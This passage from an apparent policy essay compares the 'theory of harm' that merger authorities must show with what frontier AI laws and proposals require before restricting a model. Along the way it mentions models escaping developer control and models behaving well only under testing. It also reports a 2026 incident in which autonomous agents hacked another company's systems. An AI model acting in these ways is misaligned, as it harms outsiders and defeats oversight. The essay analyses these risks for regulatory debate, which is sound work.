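The CMA did better with Giphy, a library of short looping animations (GIFs) that people add to their messages, which Facebook bought in 2020. The CMA feared that Facebook would cut off rivals such as Snapchat and TikTok from Giphy, or demand more data from them in return for access. It also had a more speculative theory about advertising. Companies such as Pepsi had begun paying Giphy to promote their GIFs, and the CMA thought this business could have grown to compete with Facebook, which had almost half of the British market for display advertising.

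Giphy had earned little from these advertisements and sold none in Britain. But it had been considering expanding abroad, and Facebook ended Giphy's advertising service at the time of the merger. The CMA did not have to predict that Giphy would succeed, because it argued that a company trying to enter a market already pressures established firms to improve, so customers lose something as soon as the attempt stops.

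In 2021 the CMA ordered Facebook, now Meta, to sell Giphy. A tribunal upheld the CMA's substantive reasoning in 2022, and Meta sold Giphy to Shutterstock in 2023.

The CMA treated some of the harm as present rather than future, partly by defining it to include the loss of Giphy's efforts to compete as well as the loss of an eventual product. It still had to show that those efforts mattered to Facebook, and evidence on that question already existed in 2020.

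The CMA had to predict more when it reviewed Microsoft's purchase of Activision. Its remaining theory of harm concerned cloud gaming, in which players stream games from a distant data centre. The CMA feared that Microsoft would make Activision's games exclusive to its own streaming service. Activision did not offer its games on such services at the time, so the CMA had to predict that it would have done so without the merger. The CMA also relied on a forecast that cloud gaming could be worth up to £11 billion worldwide by 2026.

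The rest of the CMA's case was about the present. Microsoft already had an estimated 60–70% of cloud gaming, along with the Windows operating system and a large network of data centres. The CMA blocked the original deal in April 2023. According to Robertson, this deal and Giphy were at the time the only acquisitions by the largest technology companies that any authority had prohibited outright. In July, an American judge refused the FTC's request to stop the merger.

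The European Commission looked much further ahead in 2017, when it reviewed the proposed merger of the American chemical companies Dow and DuPont. Both were developing pesticides, and a new one takes about ten years to reach farmers. As separate companies, each had a reason to keep searching, because the other might find a better product and take its customers. A merged company would have less to gain from a second research project, because the resulting pesticide would take some sales from the company's first one.

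The Commission had evidence for each part of this mechanism. Only five companies worldwide, including Dow and DuPont, could take a pesticide from the laboratory to the market. Patents showed where Dow's and DuPont's research overlapped, and the companies' own documents indicated that they would spend less on research after the merger. The Commission objected that the merger would end particular projects and reduce innovation across the industry. It could make the industry-wide claim without identifying a specific pesticide that would be lost.

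The European Commission approved the Dow/DuPont merger only after DuPont agreed to sell much of its pesticide business, including almost all of its global research organisation. The companies did not challenge the decision, so no court tested the Commission's theory of harm.

### Instagram and WhatsApp years later

An authority could instead wait to see how the market develops and break up the company if the deal turns out badly. The FTC tried this with Facebook. It had reviewed the purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 and let both go ahead. In 2020 it sued, arguing that Facebook had bought the two companies to remove threats to its monopoly. The FTC had unusually good evidence of motive, including a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

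Meta won the FTC's monopoly case against it in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, regardless of its position when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family. But by 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched videos chosen by algorithms, much as they did on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube in the market and found that Meta had no monopoly.

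After the delay, everyone knew that Instagram would become enormous. But nobody knew how much of its growth it owed to Facebook's money and engineers, and the court did not say what would have happened if it had stayed independent. The market had also changed so much that the FTC could no longer prove something that might have been easier to show in 2012. Waiting therefore produces more evidence about what happens after a merger, but not necessarily about what would have happened without it.

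### How far ahead to look

Authorities usually try to predict only the next two or three years. In June 2023 the OECD's competition committee discussed whether this was too short for digital markets, where a company that gets ahead may attract so many users that no one can catch up. Economists call this *tipping*. A merger might make a service cheaper or better for a few years and then leave users without an alternative. An OECD note adds that a mistaken approval could do more harm in such a market than in a traditional one.

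Some experts at the meeting wanted theories of harm to cover these later effects. Others replied that rapid innovation makes long forecasts even more speculative in digital markets than elsewhere. Luís Cabral, an economist at New York University, considers such forecasts unreliable and has warned that stricter merger rules could discourage people from founding start-ups, since many founders hope to sell to a larger company.

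Forecasting further ahead does not by itself give an authority more evidence. If the Office of Fair Trading had looked ten years ahead instead of two or three, it would have had the same facts about Waze and a longer period in which something unexpected could happen. Some reformers would therefore shift the burden of proof. A 2019 report for the European Commission by Jacques Crémer and two colleagues suggested that when a dominant platform buys a potential rival as part of a strategy to keep its users, the platform should have to prove that the benefits outweigh the harm.

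Google would probably have found it as hard to prove that Waze would stay small as the authority found it to prove that Waze would grow. When neither side can produce good evidence, the burden of proof more or less decides the outcome. Lawmakers who shift that burden to the companies are deciding that many uncertain deals should fail, including a good number of harmless ones.

The committee also disagreed about the standard of proof. Participants worried that new theories would be too uncertain to meet it, and that hesitant authorities would act too late. According to the OECD summary, some preferred a "balance of harms" test, which would let authorities act on unlikely outcomes that would have a large impact. The Furman Review similarly proposed to the British government in 2019 that the scale of a harm be weighed as well as its likelihood. Other participants thought the existing tests were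 flexible enough.

### The EU's new guidelines and the innovation shield

The European Commission's new guidelines give advice on killer acquisitions for the first time. The Commission tried to sort purchases of start-ups by facts that are easier to establish than their future. Gleiss Lutz's *Draft of the New EU Merger Guidelines* (2026) explains that, under the April draft, a killer acquisition is harmful only if a dominant company buys an emerging competitor that could have put significant pressure on it.

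Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) lists three ways a merger could harm innovation and investment under the draft. The merged firm might stop or delay one of two overlapping research projects. Innovation across the industry might slow because the merger combines two strong research organisations, as with Dow and DuPont. Or one of the companies might drop a planned investment that would have made it a stronger competitor. The Commission also has to consider whether the merged firm would put researchers freed from a duplicate project to good use elsewhere.

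Many other purchases of small innovative companies come under an "innovation shield", which means that the Commission is unlikely to prohibit them. In the draft, the conditions depend on how the two companies overlap:

- If the companies are not active in the same or closely related markets or areas of research, and nobody expects them to be, the shield applies.
- If one company's research project overlaps with the other's existing product, their market share must not exceed 40%, and at least three other firms must have independent projects of similar potential.
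- If two research projects overlap, the three other firms are enough.
- If the overlap is in general research capabilities, the combined share must stay below 25%.

Buyers that are trying to catch up get an exception. A company that already sells a product can buy a start-up with an overlapping research project without meeting the 40% and three-firm conditions, unless the buyer is the largest firm in the market or a *gatekeeper*, a big platform subject to special EU rules. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”* gives the example of the German software company SAP buying a cloud start-up to compete better with Microsoft and Amazon.

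These conditions spare the Commission from predicting the future of every start-up. It can count existing rival research projects, and if three others are just as promising, losing one probably matters less. But deciding whether two companies are likely to end up working in the same area of research can still mean looking up to ten years ahead, as Wolters Kluwer points out, so a buyer may not know whether the shield protects it.

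The companies most often suspected of killer acquisitions will rarely qualify. The Commission is more likely to examine their deals under a separate theory of harm called *entrenchment*, which applies when a dominant company acquires assets, such as data or technology, that make it harder to challenge. Under this theory, the Commission would not have to show that the start-up itself would have become a rival. Wolters Kluwer warns that the theory could catch too much, because a large technology company will struggle to show that an asset has no plausible connection to its main business. The theory could also discourage the biggest platforms from entering each other's markets, where they often compete hard.

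Another critic, the American law and economics research centre ICLE, argues that companies can confidently predict the outcome of fewer deals as the Commission considers more factors, and that forward-looking theories about innovation make this problem worse. In *Winning the Next Round* (2026), Mariateresa Maggiolino, a law professor at Bocconi University in Milan, argues that bringing researchers and technology together can help innovation as well as hurt competition. On this view, their concentration in one company should matter only if it weakens the rivalry to innovate. The Commission would then have to show both that a deal concentrates them and how this would weaken that rivalry.

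### Making companies answer for their predictions

Merging companies also make speculative claims, such as that together they will invent something neither could invent alone. An authority that doubts them must either block the merger and risk losing the invention, or approve it and risk losing competition. In *The Innovation Clawback* (2026), Frédéric Jenny, an economist at ESSEC Business School in France, proposes postponing part of that judgement. Authorities could approve some mergers that harm competition if the companies make a well-supported case that innovation will follow, and would then hold the companies to account for the results.

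The companies would bear part of the risk that the innovation never arrives. Jenny expects this to discourage exaggerated promises and to make authorities less reluctant to approve mergers that might help innovation. He points to similar arrangements in environmental law, research subsidies and payments for medicines.

The clawback makes good use of what the companies know, since a firm that doubts its own promises will hesitate to accept a penalty for breaking them. An authority can also check whether a promised product exists more easily than it can predict whether it will, though it may still find it hard to tell whether the merger was necessary for the product. The clawback works only if the company can still put things right, or at least pay, when the promise fails. An AI developer could accept similar terms for a promised benefit, but no later payment would make up for a catastrophe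 that killed large numbers of people.

### How much speculation is too much

A theory of harm does not fail merely because the harm is years away. The European Commission acted on pesticides that might have been ten years away, when it had documents pointing to cuts in research. The FTC lost over a fitness app that Meta could have built much sooner, because it had to prove that Meta would have decided to build it, a decision Meta had never made. An AI regulator would have existing evidence, as the Commission did, if tests showed that a model could already carry out a dangerous step. It would be closer to the FTC's position if its case depended on an ability that the model might acquire later.

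The institutions also differed, and with so few cases it is hard to separate the two explanations. The FTC had to persuade a judge from the start, while the CMA and the European Commission could decide for themselves. The FTC might have won more often with the CMA's powers, and the CMA might have lost over Giphy if it had needed a court order.

All these authorities could act on uncertain evidence, but they could act on a harm they considered unlikely only at the first stage of a British review. A one-in-ten chance of losing an important competitor is not enough to block a merger, however much customers would have benefited from that competitor.

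## What frontier AI rules now require to be shown

Most frontier AI law makes developers test their models, publish the results and report accidents. A regulator can enforce these duties without proving that any particular model would cause a disaster, so the problems that merger authorities had with Waze and Within rarely come up. They do come up when a government wants to stop a model. The EU now has the power to do this, and several American proposals would create a similar power.

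### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk, specific to the most capable models, of significant effects on the EU market because of the models' wide reach or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is too broad to serve as a theory of harm, since it would cover an engineered pandemic and might also cover widespread fake news before an election.

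A model presumptively belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject arguments it finds poorly supported. The American presumption about market shares works similarly, but with harsher consequences. Philadelphia National Bank had to give up its merger, while a developer above the threshold can still sell its model but has additional obligations. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, but that imprecision matters less when a mistake means some extra tests and paperwork for the developer.

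The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to assess a risk. Independent experts provided more in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

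Under the safety chapter, a developer works through these steps before release:

1. It identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others that its model might pose.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk. In one, a biologist who keeps failing at a laboratory step might get the missing advice from the model and go on to release a virus.
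3. It analyses the risk by testing the model, gathering other evidence and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be in numbers or in words.
4. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it set in advance. These usually divide a risk into tiers according to what a model can do, and they include a safety margin in case the tests underestimate the model.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or it restricts the model or holds it back.

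The developer then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report, which is close to a safety case, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer has to describe how its own model could cause harm and then explain why that harm is unlikely or acceptable, as if the bicycle gear maker had to write the theory of harm against its own merger and then rebut it. This makes sense because the developer knows the model best, but it also chooses most of the scenarios and decides how much risk is acceptable. If it overlooks a scenario, or prefers not to consider it, it doesn't have to rebut it. The AI Office can object, but it would need enough expertise to notice what is missing.

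The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine without showing that the model is dangerous, since withholding a document can be enough.

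The Commission can make a developer reduce a risk only after the AI Office has evaluated the model and the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That standard seems closer to the "serious doubts" with which the Commission opens an in-depth merger investigation than to the "more likely than not" standard it must meet to prohibit a merger. If so, the Commission could act on an AI harm that it considered unlikely.

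The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Oddly, the Act is vaguer about this power than about the milder one, requiring only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate" without specifying a level of concern. A developer told to withdraw its main product would probably go to court, and EU judges would have to decide how specifically the Commission must describe the harm. They would be unlikely to accept "systemic risk" alone, since EU measures must be proportionate to what they are meant to prevent.

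Unlike a large merger, a model does not need the Commission's approval before it goes on the market. The Commission can act afterwards, but a recall does little once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

### How California and New York dropped their bans

California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued to enforce the ban.

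In such a case the attorney general would normally have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, which would have required some account of how the model could lead to a critical harm. The harm did not have to be likely, because American courts usually judge whether a risk is reasonable by weighing its probability and severity against the burden of avoiding it. A small chance of mass deaths can therefore be unreasonable if a few weeks of extra work would have removed it. Merger law has no such trade-off, so the CMA could not block the bicycle merger on a 30% chance of harm, however bad the harm would be.

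Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. This complaint about regulating form instead of effects resembles the one that pushed the European Commission towards theories of harm 20 years earlier. Newsom's objection applies better to the bill's threshold than to its ban. Size determined which developers had duties, but the attorney general would still have had to show that a particular model posed an unreasonable risk.

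A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no ban. It took effect in January 2026 and defines catastrophic risk much more precisely than the AI Act defines systemic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

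- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition is roughly the general layer of a theory of harm, with a protected interest and a short list of accepted mechanisms. It leaves out some serious possibilities. If a model helped with 30 separate poisonings that killed five people each, the 150 deaths would not count, because no single incident killed more than 50 people. Nor would a gradual loss of human control with no identifiable incident. The law also disregards information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so it includes a simple version of marginal risk.

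Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess these risks, and must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

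California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and would have to prove a missing report, a false statement or a failure by the company to follow its own framework. If a developer's framework promises to withhold any model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon, the state can penalise it for breaking that promise without showing that anyone would have built such a weapon. But a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less, and $1 million is very little to a company with billions in revenue.

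Like California, New York began with a rule that would have forced someone to argue about the danger of a particular model and ended up with rules about disclosure. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and rewrite the bill along the lines of SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

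### Proposals for a federal power to block

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would impose duties that vary with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to its sponsors' summary as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

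In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Politico noted that the wording mirrored California's.

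The numbers in SB 53 determine what a developer has to write about, while those in Anthropic's draft were conditions the government had to meet before it could act, which makes them something close to a theory-of-harm requirement. The draft's most demanding word was "imminent". If tests showed that a model could guide a small group through making a biological weapon over 18 months, the government could describe every step and still struggle to call the risk imminent. Merger authorities have no such limit, and the European Commission acted on pesticides that might not have reached farmers for ten years.

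Much of the evidence would have come from independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. AI companies could have paid them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have had to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. This requirement apparently would not have covered serious risks that were not yet imminent.

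The draft infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The draft would have created a power to block releases, but a law that lets the government intervene only under certain conditions can rule out other ways of intervening. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

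Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to criticism of the company's draft AI safety bill by saying that it put existing proposals into legislative language for a few offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and says it addressed details but missed the central problem. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

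### Amodei's outline and the reaction to it

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a quite different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

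*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes proposals that would require developers to assess the risks whenever they started work on a new model or wanted to use one internally. A federal agency or a licensed private organisation would check their work, partly by staging cyberattacks to see whether anyone could steal the model. Evaluators working inside the company would have roughly the same access as an employee. They could therefore read what staff wrote before anyone had a case to defend, which is the kind of evidence merger authorities value most.

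Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The wait is a small first step toward a speed limit meant to stop AI models from building better versions of themselves without human guidance. Nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous for the wait to apply, just as companies in the United States have to wait 30 days after notifying a merger, however harmless it is.

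Amodei would also have the government block new models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The government would have to assess what a model can do and how well the company has prepared for it, but not say who would use the model or for what. This works like a presumption of harm from market share, except that the presumption is based on capability instead of concentration, and a company can rebut it by showing good safeguards.

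OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar proposal the same day. By Deutscher's account, it would make progress past each threshold depend on "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". That puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters a great deal. If the government instead had to prove the safeguards inadequate, a company could win simply because nobody knew how to test them.

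Blocking development is also harder to justify with evidence than blocking a release, because the model may not exist yet. The FTC lost its case over Within because it could not show what Meta would have decided to build. A government trying to stop a training run would have to predict what the finished model could do, probably from earlier and smaller models. A company's security is easier to assess, since auditors can attack its systems today. Amodei's test would therefore work best when a company is visibly unprepared, and less well when the company has taken every precaution anyone can think of and the new model may still be dangerous.

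Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they comply with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts Amodei's broader view that careful engineering can make the risks very small. Liability would postpone the hardest questions of proof until after an accident.

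Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI called for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). In September, before Amodei published the outline, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

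The biggest developers may have commercial reasons to want strict rules. A company with hundreds of safety researchers can demonstrate good safeguards far more easily than a new competitor can, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers could protect the companies that asked for it. But we can't judge whether the danger is real from their interest in the rule. Merger authorities face the same problem when rivals complain about a deal.

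Amodei calls his plan an early outline, and its chances depend on the next Congress. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats take over both chambers in January and may well pass an AI bill, but Trump could veto it.

### When a theory of harm becomes unavoidable

The table lists what each of these laws and proposals would require someone to show. It omits the FRONTIER Act because the Act's main duties resemble those in the state laws.

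| Law or proposal | Harm named | Causal pathway | Who must show what | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk, broadly defined | Developer writes scenarios under the Code | Developer justifies the remaining risk; Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to order mitigation | Restrict, withdraw or recall |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Three general routes in the law | State proves a breach of reporting duties or of the developer's framework | None |
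| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | State proves a breach of the developer's duties | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Needed to prove a case | State proves an "unreasonable risk" | Court order |
| Anthropic's October draft | Much as in SB 53 | One of three listed routes | Government shows a foreseeable, imminent risk | Block release or use |
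| Amodei's outline | Misuse and loss of control | None for the individual model | Capability has outrun safety and security | Block development |

The two state laws give the regulator no power over a model and do not require it to explain how a model would hurt anybody. The laws and proposals that would let the government stop a model differ widely on what it must show first. The EU left much of that question to its courts. SB 1047 relied on a familiar idea from accident law, and Anthropic's draft specified the harm, how it would come about and when. Amodei would replace the account of how a model would cause harm with a comparison between what the model can do and how well its developer has prepared.

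The choice between the last two would matter in practice. For example, Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said there had been no security incident or credible concern about one, and that Anthropic wanted more time to prepare. A government with the powers in the October draft could not have ordered that delay. Under Amodei's November outline, it might have been able to if the next model was going to cross a capability threshold before the company was ready.

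## The case for requiring a theory of harm before restricting AI

Under Amodei's outline, a government could stop a model without explaining how it would hurt anyone. People who distrust that power want the government to explain the harm first. They argue that officials often misjudge new things and that mistaken bans tend to last. The best-known version of this argument comes from antitrust and is over 40 years old.

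### Why Easterbrook wanted antitrust to lean towards permission

In *Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) started from the difficulty of telling useful business practices from harmful ones. Companies that cooperate may be fixing prices or making a better product. The same kind of cooperation goes on inside every large firm without objection, and he noted that Exxon involves far more of it than the average cartel.

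Easterbrook wanted antitrust law to minimise error costs plus the expense of running the system. That goal alone doesn't favour permission, and he reached his conclusion by adding three premises.

Courts make many mistakes, especially about practices they haven't seen before. *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* extends this point to new products and business methods. Economists tended at first to explain these as attempts at monopoly, and judges were hostile too, but later research almost always found benefits that both had missed. In 1911, for example, the US Supreme Court banned manufacturers from setting minimum prices for the shops that sold their goods. Economists later pointed out that minimum prices can encourage shops to train their staff, because discounters can't undercut them.

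The second premise is that a wrongly banned practice stays banned. Later courts follow the ruling and other companies avoid the practice, so nobody collects evidence that it would have helped. The Supreme Court kept its automatic ban on minimum resale prices until 2007, although Congress let states make exceptions for several decades.

The third premise is that markets gradually correct the mistake of wrongly allowing a monopoly, because the monopoly's high prices attract competitors. Suppose the monopoly costs customers €10 million in the first year and new competitors halve the loss every year after that. The total loss never exceeds €20 million. If the court instead bans a practice that would have saved customers €4 million a year, the loss passes €20 million in the sixth year and keeps growing. On these premises, a court that can't tell which mistake it is about to make should allow the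 practice.

Easterbrook proposed simple filters that a plaintiff would have to pass before a court attempted a full inquiry. One was whether the company had any market power. Another was whether it could profit from the practice by harming consumers, which is close to the incentive question in the bicycle example. He was also suspicious of lawsuits by competitors, who may object to a practice because customers like it.

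*The Limits Of Antitrust And The Chicago School Tradition* (Priest, 2010) traces these ideas to Aaron Director and Ronald Coase, who trusted markets more than governments to correct monopoly and expected judges to err. Economists outside that tradition dispute how quickly monopolies fade.

### From antitrust to AI

*‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), describes Easterbrook's ideas as perhaps the most influential in modern antitrust. ICLE, which also criticised the new EU merger guidelines, has applied similar reasoning to AI. In *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, it observes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and many others still compete fiercely, despite years of warnings from regulators that the largest technology companies are about to take over. It fears that officials acting on such predictions will block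 the investments and cloud-computing deals that help AI developers grow.

*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) compares competition authorities to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, mainly disputes the theory that companies such as Microsoft can extend their power into AI by investing in developers. He argues that developers usually work with several big platforms at once, so it is hard for any one platform to shut out its rivals. He adds that the arrangements let each side contribute what it is good at, with platforms providing money and data centres and developers providing researchers.

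Barnett adds that digital markets often change leaders suddenly. Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm lost their positions to the iPhone and Android phones within a few years. He also cites a survey in which the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. That example is weaker than it appears, because Facebook's parent company also owns Instagram, whose share rose from 52% to 62% in the same survey.

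Barnett wants the government to act on one harm he thinks is already happening, AI developers' use of copyrighted work without permission. He objects to acting on predicted harms and to making companies disprove them. OpenAI's proposal that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards would deliberately put that burden on companies.

Barnett and the International Center for Law & Economics write about harm to competition, and their arguments don't settle whether a government should stop a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Easterbrook's third premise doesn't carry over to AI safety, because a new competitor may take a dominant AI company's lead but can't undo a pandemic. His first two premises may still hold, since officials could misjudge a model and a mistaken ban could be hard to reverse.

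*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a broader argument about all new technology. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, finds that people have marveled at inventions from the printing press to the elevator to ChatGPT, then feared them, then regulated them. He would rely mostly on old, general rules about negligence, fraud, contracts and crime, which courts adapt case by case. He argues that lawmakers can't gather enough up-to-date knowledge about AI to write good special rules, and that agencies' rules soon go out of date because they are so laborious to change. He therefore thinks new law should be "rare, modest, and general".

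Dickinson's discussion of AI covers defamation, liability, deepfakes and manipulative design. These harms have identifiable victims, who can sue afterwards. The common law works less well for catastrophes, because a company has little financial reason to worry about damages beyond what it can pay. Judges can also forbid conduct that threatens harm, but they usually require proof that the harm is serious and imminent. Leaving AI to the common law would therefore impose a very strict theory-of-harm requirement on anyone who wanted to stop a release.

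### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, address catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They predict that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic new laws.

A risk is *speculative*, as the term is used here, if nobody knows whether it is actually zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations then ruled out an impact. A forecast that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening within ten years is different, because the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

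Narayanan and Kapoor firmly classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions on a vast scale, as speculative. They reason that companies test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before it controlled anything important. They accept that a system might behave well only while people are testing it, but regard this as an engineering problem.

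A later incident casts some doubt on this reasoning. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, groups of autonomous agents that OpenAI had created hacked into another company's systems. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it suggests that ordinary caution does not always catch dangerous behaviour before it affects outsiders.

They object to restrictions partly on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe don't justify restrictions either, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to base them on. The argument isn't about antitrust, but it similarly implies that a government should give reasons that people outside the AI safety movement can check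 before it licenses AI models or bans some of them.

They also doubt that such restrictions would work. Many organisations know how to build capable models, so a limit on who may have one becomes harder to enforce as costs fall. Such a limit also leaves society exposed if a single powerful model leaks. They prefer *resilience*, meaning measures that make harm less likely or less severe wherever it comes from. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a would-be bioterrorist whether the instructions came from an AI model or a library. An email filter catches fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

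Narayanan and Kapoor support some regulation, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, partly because these produce evidence about which risks are real. A review in Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

They have since qualified their position. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's dangers make it an abnormal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they set out three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

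- It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate, without evidence that the harm has occurred.
- It burdens companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it.
- It bypasses the normal political process, for instance through an emergency order.

They think an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has. They do not rule out precaution, and they would expect less justification if there were no milder way to reduce the risk.

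The same essay concedes that its prediction that AI will spread slowly does not rule out misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. It accepts that AI may favour attackers over defenders in cybersecurity for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. It says restricting access to the strongest models might help in the short run, but predicts that freely downloadable models will catch up within months. It also describes voluntary government tests before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

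In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it. Amodei's speed limit is meant to address that same possibility, so the framework gives lawmakers less guidance there than it does on misuse.

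### What a stated theory would change

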